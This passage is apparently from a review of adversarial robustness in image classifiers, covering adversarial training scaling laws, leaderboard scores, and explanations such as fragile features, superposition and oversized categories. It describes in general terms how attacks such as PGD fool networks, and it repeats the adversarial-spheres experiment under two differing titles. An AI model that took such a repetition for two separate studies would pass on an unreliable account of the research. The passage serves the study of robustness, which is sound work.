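They concluded that people are more robust than models at every mask strength. Their data support this only for the heaviest mask, since the retrained ResNet-50 did better than people at the two lighter ones. The human score for the heaviest mask comes from 150 answers, so its margin of error is about four points even if the answers are independent. That makes people's six-point lead over the best model suggestive, though their lead over the ordinary ResNet-50 is not in doubt.

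The retrained ResNet-50 had trained for three more passes through ImageNet, with masks on half of the images. It matched a DINOv2 model trained on about a hundred times as many images. Examples of the right alteration can therefore replace a great deal of ordinary data, as long as the developer knows which alteration to expect.

To test how far this protection extends, Zimmerli and colleagues trained three such networks and varied the masks. Although two of the networks had trained only on triangular masks, attacks using polygons with 5 or 20 sides succeeded less than 16% of the time against all three, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% against the ordinary network. Heavier masks and masks turned by 45 degrees also did little damage. New colours did more damage. The network trained on a single colour scheme did worse on a second one, and all three did worse on a scheme that none had seen, which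 is a small example of an unforeseen attack. The network trained on random shapes in two colour schemes did best, leading the others by 18 points on masks whose shape and colours were both new. More variety in training widened the protection but did not make it general. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, the three networks scored between 75% and 77%, a few points below the ordinary network's 80%.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

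To make a network robust to worst-case changes, the training data must include attacks. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's performance from its size and the amount of data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) derived what they call the first scaling laws for adversarial training, using CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

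CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so Bartoldson and colleagues used diffusion models, programs that turn random noise into pictures, to produce up to 100 million new ones per generator. They measured each generator's quality by its Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and equals 0 when the two match. The seven generators had FIDs from 35.5 down to 1.65. They then trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on datasets of 5 million to 100 million pictures. With few exceptions, they showed a network each picture only once, so that the fit would reflect the value of a new picture.

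For a network with N parameters trained on D pictures of perfect quality, their main formula is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48.

L is a test loss that mixes performance on unaltered and attacked pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second as the dataset grows, and the third never shrinks. Imperfect pictures raise this floor, multiplying 0.48 by (1 + FID)^0.16. They also multiply the 9.89 by (1 + FID)^−0.28. A second fit turns loss into robust accuracy:

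robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

This is accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to come out about one point above AutoAttack.

The small exponents make progress slow. With the best generator, going from 10 million pictures to 100 million adds 5.7 points of robust accuracy. Another tenfold increase adds 3.4 points, and the one after that adds 2.0. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold, from 32 million to 316 million, adds about 3.4 points.

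With unlimited parameters and unlimited perfect pictures, only the floor of 0.48 remains, and predicted robust accuracy levels off at 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48, or about 90%. With the best generator available in the study, it levels off at 84%, and with a mediocre one (FID 14.3) at 70%, however many pictures the generator makes. More data of the same quality therefore cannot remove the limit that poor data places on robustness.

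Bartoldson and colleagues used the fits to plan their largest run. They trained a 366-million-parameter network on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different synthetic pictures, and mixed in one real photograph for every seven synthetic ones. The network reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% standard accuracy. The formula gives about 74% robust accuracy for a run of this size, so it is still accurate somewhat beyond the range it was fitted to.

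Its long-range forecasts are less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect CIFAR-10 data, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their largest run took a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates the fit by a factor of nearly a billion. The height of the plateau also depends on the form of the equation. An alternative equation that fitted the poorest data better has a floor of 0.52, which converts to a plateau of 87%. The forecast also assumes that training methods stay the same, which is why Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient algorithms and better designs. The fits do show that scaling alone will not bring the methods of 2024 to human level at any realistic cost.

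### Pictures that no longer fit their label

A plateau below 100% could mean that networks have a permanent weakness or that the test is faulty. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three people labelled the attacked versions and then the originals. OpenAI's GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

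The people labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly on average, roughly a quarter fewer than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures perfectly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 would score 85.31% on the same assumption.

Some of the attacked pictures no longer looked like the original object. In one, a horse had come to look like a different animal. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the raters and the network agreed on the same wrong class, and the rest no longer showed any clear object. Invalid pictures are not true adversarial examples. A budget of 8/255 was supposed to rule them out, but evidently it does not always do so on pictures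 of 32 by 32 pixels.

Invalid pictures account for 28% of the network's failures. Excluding them raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. The network still trails people by about 17 points on pictures that people can recognise, so the invalid pictures explain only part of its weakness.

The match between the two 90% figures means less than it seems to, because one is the limit of a curve fitted to networks and the other comes from three members of the research team looking at pictures made to fool one particular network. An attack aimed at human vision might fool people more often. The number of invalid pictures also depends on the network under attack. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. As networks improve, a fixed budget may produce more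 invalid pictures, which would lower the highest possible score on the test.

### Leaderboard scores in 2026

Progress on the public leaderboard has slowed since that run. When Bunzel surveyed RobustBench in July 2026, the newest of its 98 CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 dated from 2024. The highest AutoAttack score was 75.28%, for a network modified after training with MeanSparse. Even this small advance is in doubt, because the score tables that Croce and colleagues publish with their software list the same design at 73.10%, just behind the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues. Those files last changed in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The lower figure probably comes from a stronger outside attack, since RobustBench also counts results from those.

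The scaling law is consistent with this standstill. It predicts that using ten times the parameters and ten times the images, which takes about a hundred times the computation, would raise robust accuracy from about 74% to 78% with the same generator. No entry on the leaderboard reflects a run of that size. However, the scores could also be flat because researchers moved on to other problems, so they don't confirm a plateau.

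On ImageNet, the top entry in the tables reaches 59.68% robust accuracy and 78.62% standard accuracy. About two pictures in five fail under attack, even though the perturbation budget is half that of CIFAR-10. Scores close to the top also vary with the choice of test pictures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 pictures for a network listed at 59.56% in the tables. The forecast of 90% applies only to CIFAR-10, and Bartoldson and colleagues leave ImageNet to later work.

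### Synthetic data, model size and better training

The CIFAR-10 tables contain enough similar networks to estimate roughly how much of the gain in robustness came from more data. Most are WideResNets, whose names give their depth and width. WideResNet-70-16 has about seven times as many parameters as WideResNet-28-10.

| What changed | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training method, no extra pictures (2019 to 2024) | WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08% → 57.09% |
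| Extra real photographs (2020) | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% → 65.87% |
| Synthetic pictures and newer recipes (2020 to 2023) | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% → 70.69% |
| Larger network, same project (2023) | 28-10 → 70-16 | 67.31% → 70.69% |
| Smaller network, more pictures, same computation (2024) | 70-16 → 82-8 | 70.69% → 71.59% |
| Larger network and more pictures (2024) | 82-8 → 94-16 | 71.59% → 73.71% |

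Extra pictures made the largest difference. The 13.6-point rise with synthetic data overstates their effect, because training recipes improved in the same years. Scores for the same network went from 64.20% to 66.10% in 2021 and to 70.69% in 2023, when better diffusion models became available. The extra pictures also reduced the loss of standard accuracy that comes with making a network robust. Between the first and last of these WideResNet-70-16 entries, standard accuracy rose from 85.29% to 93.25%, though the best ordinary networks in Bunzel's survey reach 99.5%.

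The generators had learned from CIFAR-10, so synthetic pictures add little new information. They help mainly by giving attacks more starting points, as new photographs do. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on synthetic pictures alone, and it reached 71.7%. This fits the theoretical result that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, a connection they also make. Their scaling laws also showed that the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data it had seen. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, did better.

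The effect of model size is steadier. In five projects that trained both WideResNet-28-10 and WideResNet-70-16 with extra images, the larger network gained between 2.3 and 3.5 points, and the scaling law predicts 2.9. On ImageNet, one project's ConvNeXt networks also improved with size, from 49.46% for the smallest to 57.70% for the largest. Design and training recipe matter a good deal there too. The four networks in Reznik and colleagues' main comparison were all adversarially trained on ImageNet with the same budget, and their robust accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

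### Robust accuracy and human judgement

A network that resists small changes may still classify pictures differently from people. Reznik and colleagues tested this by generating 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet networks labeled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture. The four networks matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice at least 85% of the time.

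The scores near 50% show only that none of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others. They must average about 50%, because whenever two networks disagree and a person has to side with one, one network is scored right and the other wrong. A fairer comparison tested 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, since these pictures were built to make robust networks disagree. Still, it appears in networks with some of the highest scores on the leaderboard, so higher robust accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network has learned to tell objects apart the way people do.

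## What networks learn that makes them easy to fool

Even highly robust networks often classify pictures differently from people, so they probably recognise objects in a different way. Three explanations of adversarial examples start from this difference. Networks may rely on patterns too faint for people to notice, they may store more patterns than they have room for, or they may assign far too many pictures to each class. The explanations overlap, but they differ on which data would help.

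### Useful patterns that are easy to change

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial examples come from real regularities in photographs. Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so if a faint texture helps to tell cats from dogs, the classifier can learn to use the texture just as it uses the ears. An attacker can then change the texture while leaving the ears alone.

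Their definitions use two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst allowed change:

E[min over δ ∈ Δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

By this definition, a non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second. Suppose two features each have a first average of 0.8. If an attacker can shift one of them by 0.3 on every picture, its second average is 0.5 and it is robust. If the attacker can shift the other by 2 on every picture, its second average is −1.2 and it now points to the wrong class. Ordinary training uses only the first average, so it treats both features alike.

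To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the fragile features from CIFAR-10. They paired each training picture with a second one chosen without regard to the first one's class, then adjusted the second picture's pixels until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same numbers for both. The adjusted picture has the patterns that the robust network uses in the first picture, but its other patterns come from the second and so don't predict the first picture's label. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted pictures was accurate on the original test set and resisted attacks on it. When an ordinary network guided the adjustments instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

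Robustness can therefore depend on the training pictures even when the training method stays the same. But this way of making the pictures requires a network that has already been adversarially trained, so it does not remove the need for adversarial training.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took a picture of, say, a dog, chose another class such as "cat", altered the picture until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and stored it with the label "cat". A person looking at the training set would see dogs labelled as cats, ships labelled as frogs, and so on.

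They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, and it classified ordinary, correctly labelled pictures well. It could not have learned what cats look like from the visible dogs, so the useful information must have been in the small changes. If those changes had only exploited quirks of the attacked network, the new network would have learned the quirks and failed on real cats.

Ilyas and colleagues made two versions of the training set. In one, they chose each new label at random, so the visible object was almost useless for predicting it. In the other, they gave every picture in a class the same wrong label. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns visible shapes will call ordinary dogs cats and score badly. Networks trained on this version also classified ordinary pictures correctly, which is stronger evidence that they had learned from the fragile patterns.

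The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that an attack may also add faint traces of robust features, such as a cat's shape. With random labels, nothing cancels these traces, so a network can learn from them. Goh found that they could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label version. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that the fixed-label version controls for this, because the visible object there, such as a dog, points firmly to the wrong answer and would outweigh a faint trace of a cat.

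*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) also identifies a gap in the definitions. A feature can count as useful and non-robust when it is really a robust, useful pattern combined with a fragile, useless one. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this, but argued that such mixtures cannot explain the experiment, because an attack would flip only the useless part and a network trained on the result would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class.

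Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was just copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed, but said that this supports their case. The effect appears even when the two networks have different designs, so the new network cannot be copying parameters. It must be copying features, and its success on ordinary pictures shows that those features are useful there.

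### Some adversarial examples are only errors

The most important objection is that fragile features may not be the only cause of adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that reflect defects of one classifier rather than patterns in the data. These examples do not transfer to other networks, and new networks cannot learn anything useful from them. Nakkiran also built a dataset on which, according to Engstrom and colleagues, ordinary networks stayed robust as long as they did not overfit and the labels contained no errors.

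Ilyas and colleagues had not ruled out such cases. They claim that fixing every defect of this kind would still leave the vulnerability that comes from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two by using the term "adversarial bugs" only for examples that do not directly use fragile features.

More pictures can reduce overfitting and average out wrong labels, so they may remove some bugs, but they should also make fragile features easier to learn. With n pictures, the measured agreement between a feature and the label has a random error of about 1/√n. A pattern whose true agreement is 0.01 is hard to distinguish from noise with 1,000 pictures, where the error is 0.03, but easy to detect with a million, where it is 0.001. A larger dataset therefore helps a network find fainter patterns, and nothing in ordinary training favours the robust ones.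 This fits the result of Carmon and colleagues, whose extra pictures gave an ordinarily trained network no robust accuracy.

### More features than dimensions

Fragile features are patterns in pictures, and a network must represent them internally. Each layer represents a picture as a list of numbers, one per neuron. Researchers who study the inside of networks often use "feature" to mean a direction in the space of these lists. Moving in one direction might mean "more fur", and moving in another might mean "more metal". A layer with m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but it can represent more than m features if their directions overlap slightly and few of them are active at once. Representing more features than there are neurons in this way is called superposition.

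The overlap has a cost. Let feature i have direction vᵢ, of length 1, and strength aᵢ. Reading the strength of feature j from the layer gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i.

This sum is called interference. Suppose each overlap vⱼ · vᵢ is either +0.1 or −0.1. An ordinary picture with three other features active at strength 1 typically produces interference of about 0.17. An attacker can instead activate 100 features at strength 0.05 each, choosing those with positive overlaps, so that their contributions add up to 0.5. That is nearly three times the interference, from a total change that, measured as a distance, is less than a third as large as the one the three ordinary features make. The same arithmetic applies to pixels in the linear account.

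*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability. In its small artificial networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, but the paper made no firm claim about how much superposition matters in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained artificial networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Making each feature active less often led the networks to store more features and made them easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of stored features. In these networks, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other.

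The one exception they found was that vulnerability dropped when the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features seems to matter as well as their number.

### Evidence from controlled bottlenecks

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with a known right answer. Each input contains evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A network has to pass this evidence through a bottleneck of m numbers. Because the researchers could recompute the correct class after an attack, they could exclude attacks that changed it.

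When m equalled k, the network gave each class its own perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any budget they tried. Robust accuracy fell as they put more classes into the same space:

| Classes per dimension (k/m) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, two-number bottleneck | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Robust accuracy, five-number bottleneck | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

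Adding classes also makes the task harder, which could explain part of the fall but is unlikely to explain most of it. Ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, while eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%.

Superposition may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If evidence for certain classes often appears together, networks learn to keep those classes from interfering, which limits how they can arrange the directions. When the inputs were uncorrelated, separately trained networks found different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred. With strong correlations across all classes, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98% of attacks transferred.

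Stevinson and colleagues also derived the best attack from the feature directions and found that PGD produced almost the same one, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network is linear. That makes their formula the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and PGD follows gradients by design.

They then added bottlenecks to vision transformers, a common type of image network. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with a bottleneck of two numbers and 0.16 with ten. Networks without a bottleneck can show the same effect. Stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small,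 reduced the number of dimensions a network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

However, these results concern the form of attacks rather than how often they succeed. With an attack budget of 2/255, robust accuracy was 11.5% for the network with the two-number bottleneck and 13.8% for the network with ten numbers for ten classes. Standard accuracy rose much more, from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues take this to suggest that the vulnerability does not come from a general lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures improved along with standard accuracy. But relieving the crowding in the last layer barely improved robustness. Earlier layers may still be crowded, or something else may be the main cause. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and that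 an attack will use whichever weakness needs the smallest change.

### Does robust training reduce superposition?

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so researchers estimate it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's numbers from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Gorton and Lewis applied sparse autoencoders to versions of ResNet-18, an image network, trained on ImageNet with different attack budgets. Reconstruction was better for more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis read as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks also activated many extra features. In the last block of layers, an average of 351 features were active on attacked pictures, compared with 126 on ordinary ones.

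Both findings are indirect. Gorton and Lewis could not change the superposition in ResNet-18 to test whether its robustness would also change, and a layer might become easier to reconstruct for reasons unrelated to superposition.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that robust training does not always reduce superposition. They counted "effective features" with a formula based on entropy:

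F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the layer's total activity. A hundred equally active features give F = 100, while F is close to 1 if a single feature accounts for nearly everything. On tasks with two classes, adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value. On tasks with ten classes, it lowered F by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features while the late layers gained up to four times as many.

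If superposition alone caused vulnerability, a network should not become more robust as its layers grow more crowded. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity can add protective features, whereas one with little capacity has to discard features. Gorton and Lewis's ImageNet results fit this pattern, since ImageNet is demanding for a network as small as ResNet-18. The feature counts depend on how well the sparse autoencoder works, so they are more reliable for comparing networks than as absolute numbers.

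Where adversarial training reduces superposition, it may do so by discarding fragile features, which leaves the network fewer features to store. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used artificial networks like those of Gorton and Lewis, but chose in advance which features would be fragile. Thirty of the 100 features had an amplitude of 6.0, and the seventy fragile ones had an amplitude of 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly those seventy at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped no features at the two highest levels.

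The set-up makes this outcome hard to avoid. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, or about 1 at the highest sparsity. An active weak feature had a value of about 0.19, so an attacker could erase or create one with a fraction of the budget. The networks also had to reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them, so no feature was useful for predicting a label. Elimadi acknowledges that these features only approximate those of Ilyas and colleagues and that the explanation still needs testing in real networks.

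### Categories that accept almost anything

Salvatore and colleagues look instead at all the pictures a network would accept as a member of a class, including pictures no camera would ever take. For a class c, they define the network's perceptual manifold as the set of inputs to which it gives that class with more than 90% confidence:

PM = {x ∈ [0,1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}.

D is the number of pixel values. To sample this set, they begin with random noise and change the pixels along the gradient until the network's confidence passes 90%. They then ask in how many directions the samples vary. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

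(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

| Network | Pixel values | Photographs of one class | Network's set for one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
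| CLIP | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

A second estimate of dimension, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, is about 20 for CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the network's set. This method underestimates high dimensions, so the real gap is probably larger.

Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because each added dimension multiplies the number of possible pictures. With ten distinguishable settings per dimension, 20 dimensions allow 10²⁰ pictures and 3,060 allow 10³⁰⁶⁰. Samples from the ordinary networks' sets look like noise to people. CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text, had a set just as large for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

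CLIP's figures call for some caution because its set is defined differently. Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.6 between picture and text, while real photographs typically reach only about 0.3 with simple descriptions. The set therefore leaves out ordinary photographs of bedrooms and contains mainly pictures that an optimiser has pushed to much higher similarity scores.

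### From dimension to distance

A set that extends in nearly every direction should pass close to nearly every picture. Salvatore and colleagues made this precise by modelling the set as a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random among pictures with D pixel values. If both the picture and the ellipsoid's centre are uniformly random, each pixel value has a variance of 1/12 in either of them, so their difference has a variance of 1/6. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, the whole difference counts as distance, which gives (D − d)/6. In the other d directions, the picture lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts. The expected squared distance is roughly

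(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius.

For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues drew the radii evenly from 6 to 30, which makes R about 19.3. A 20-dimensional ellipsoid is at a squared distance of 3,052/6, or about 509, from a random picture, almost as far as another random picture (512). If the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions, the first term vanishes and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11. They report about 50 for this case. The formula gives a lower figure because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, which ignores the ellipsoid's short axes.

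The distance falls sharply as the dimension rises, but the model does not by itself produce adversarial examples. An attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, and even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is usually much further away than that. The sets of real networks must come closer to ordinary pictures than this model implies, and their dimension alone does not explain how.

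### A test across 18 networks

If oversized categories cause the vulnerability, more robust networks should have smaller ones. Salvatore and colleagues measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and found that the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, still about 25 times the figure for photographs. As the dimension fell, the squared distance from random noise to the set grew from near zero to about 600. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

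The samples also changed. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the sets for horse, dog and deer had dimensions between 80 and 140, measured by participation ratio, and some of their samples looked like the animals. Samples from sets with much higher dimensions were noise, even in fairly robust networks.

These correlations don't show that a lower dimension makes a network robust. Nearly all the networks had some kind of adversarial training, and better training could raise robust accuracy and shrink the categories without one causing the other. The two measurements are also not independent. Every sample starts as noise and remains almost pure noise if a tiny change is enough to reach 90% confidence. A million pictures of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, practically the same as the ordinary network's 3,060. A short distance therefore produces a high measured dimension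 almost automatically, and a short distance to every class is nearly the same thing as vulnerability.

Part of the apparent shrinkage may come from the confidence threshold, which is a stricter standard for robust networks. Ordinary networks often give correctly classified test pictures a confidence of 95% or more, while robust ones give 60% to 70%. A 90% threshold therefore excludes typical photographs from a robust network's set but not from an ordinary network's.

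Robustness can also improve a lot while the categories stay large. One network in the study had 43% robust accuracy, but its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A direct test of cause would be to train a network for a lower dimension without showing it any attacks, then measure its robust accuracy. None of the 18 networks was trained for a lower dimension.

### Where the explanations agree and differ

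The fragile-feature and superposition explanations are compatible. Gorton and Lewis suggest that, in the experiment with mislabelled pictures, an attack towards "cat" activates many useful features that happen to overlap with the cat direction. A new network could learn from those features, which would explain why it does well on ordinary pictures. Both explanations also account for transfer, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar features and arrange them in similar ways.

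Oversized categories are harder to reconcile with the other two explanations. A network that does not use a pattern will accept a picture whatever value that pattern takes, so dropping fragile features should make its categories larger. For example, a classifier that used only one pixel would accept about half of all possible pictures. Yet Salvatore and colleagues found smaller categories in robust networks, and argue that fragile features alone cannot explain why the whole set of accepted pictures shrinks. The two findings may be compatible if robust networks require large changes in the few patterns they still use. Those changes would account for most of the variation among the samples and lower the participation ratio, even if the set remained wide in other directions.

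The explanations also differ on whether a larger network trained on the same pictures would be harder to fool. Extra size should help if crowding is the main problem, but under ordinary training it should make little difference if the problem is fragile features, because those features remain useful. The evidence so far favours fragile features on this point, since widening the bottleneck did little to help the vision transformers. Size does help in adversarial training, as the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts, which is consistent with Bereska and colleagues' suggestion that robust networks need spare capacity for protective features.

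All three explanations imply that attacked pictures with correct labels should help more than additional ordinary photographs, but for different reasons. If fragile features cause the errors, the useful pictures are those in which these features no longer predict the label, such as attacked pictures and the edited ones that Ilyas and colleagues made.

If superposition makes networks easy to fool, more varied training photographs could make the problem worse, because they give the network more features to store. Stevinson and colleagues expect crowding to persist in large models because the number of concepts worth representing grows with the model. They also found that data can change how a network arranges its features. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 placed similar classes close together, in much the same way each time. Networks first trained on 14 million other pictures spaced the classes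 about evenly, in an order that varied between runs. Their account of transfer implies that attacks exploiting this layer should carry over less well between these networks, although each network could still be vulnerable.

If oversized categories are to blame, the training data lack pictures that belong to no class. Photographs vary in only about 20 directions, so a network learns little from even billions of them about how to treat the other directions. A developer could add noise and other meaningless pictures and train the network to be unsure about them, but there are far too many to cover by random sampling. Attacks select pictures more efficiently, because they find ones that are close to real pictures and that the network wrongly accepts into a category. Salvatore and colleagues similarly think that synthetic training pictures help because they bring a network's categories closer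 to the pictures that occur in reality.

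## Whether adversarial examples are inevitable

If adversarial examples come from what networks learn, better data or training could in principle remove them. Some researchers have argued instead that the geometry of high-dimensional spaces makes adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier. Others have argued that robust classifiers exist but take too long to find.

### Errors on a sphere

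*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) makes the geometric argument with a task simple enough to analyse completely. Each point lies on one of two spheres that share a centre in 500-dimensional space, and the classifier must tell which. One sphere has radius 1 and the other 1.3, so a program that measures the distance to the centre never makes a mistake.

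"Adversarial Spheres" (Gilmer et al., 2018) reports an experiment in which a neural network learned to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. After training on 50 million random points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), keeping each altered point on its own sphere so that the correct answer could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

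To see why errors can be so rare and yet so close, suppose that a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere. The errors are furthest from the other points, on average, when they form a round cap at one pole. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, such a cap begins 1.37 from the equator, measured along the surface. In n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. A cap with 1% of the surface then begins only 2.33/√n above it, or 0.10 for n = 500. More generally, for a classifier with accuracy p,

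average distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure: any set with a noticeable share of the probability lies close to almost every point.

The bound holds for every classifier that makes errors. To double the distance from 0.10 to 0.21, a classifier must reduce its error rate from 1% to about two in a million. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to the bound, so their errors were about as far away as possible for their error rates.

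The bound does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and on this task enough data could produce one. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network that adds up squared quantities, which suits spheres. This network classifies every point correctly if its 500 coefficients all lie between 0.59 and 1. With 50 million training points, all of them did. With one million, the network still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside that range and it had adversarial examples. More data eliminated adversarial examples for a design that suited the task, but not for the general-purpose network.

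Training could also create adversarial examples. When the squaring network started from a perfect solution and training continued, its average loss fell but its worst-case loss rose. After 1,000 steps, it had adversarial examples.

### A theorem that does not need errors

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* distinguishes limits that follow from a classifier's ordinary errors, as on the spheres, from limits that apply to every classifier. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem that covers even classifiers with no ordinary errors. It concerns pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1 and an ℓ₂ budget of ε. For a random picture from a given class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong or that it has an adversarial example is at least

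1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U is the highest probability density of the class, and equals 1 if the class spreads evenly over all possible pictures. An attack that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves the picture an ℓ₂ distance of about 1.74. At that distance, with U = 1, all but about one picture in two billion would be vulnerable.

The theorem assumes that the classifier labels every possible picture and assigns at most half of them to the class in question. It also counts any change of label as a successful attack, even if a person would agree that the picture now shows something else. Its most important assumption is that U is not too large.

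That assumption fails easily. Suppose each pixel value in a class is spread evenly over 99% of its range instead of all of it. The density rises by a factor of 1/0.99 for each of the 3,072 values, which makes U about 2.6 × 10¹³. The formula then gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. The class could still be vulnerable, for instance if other classes share the same range, but this theorem does not prove it.

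Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, and Shafahi and colleagues showed that this kind of structure can cancel the effect of dimension. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that doubling a digit's width and height exactly doubles the ℓ₂ distance at which adversarial examples become unavoidable. The image's ℓ₂ norm also doubles, so the larger digits are no more vulnerable relative to that norm. Ordinary networks were still much easier to fool on enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attributed to weak training.

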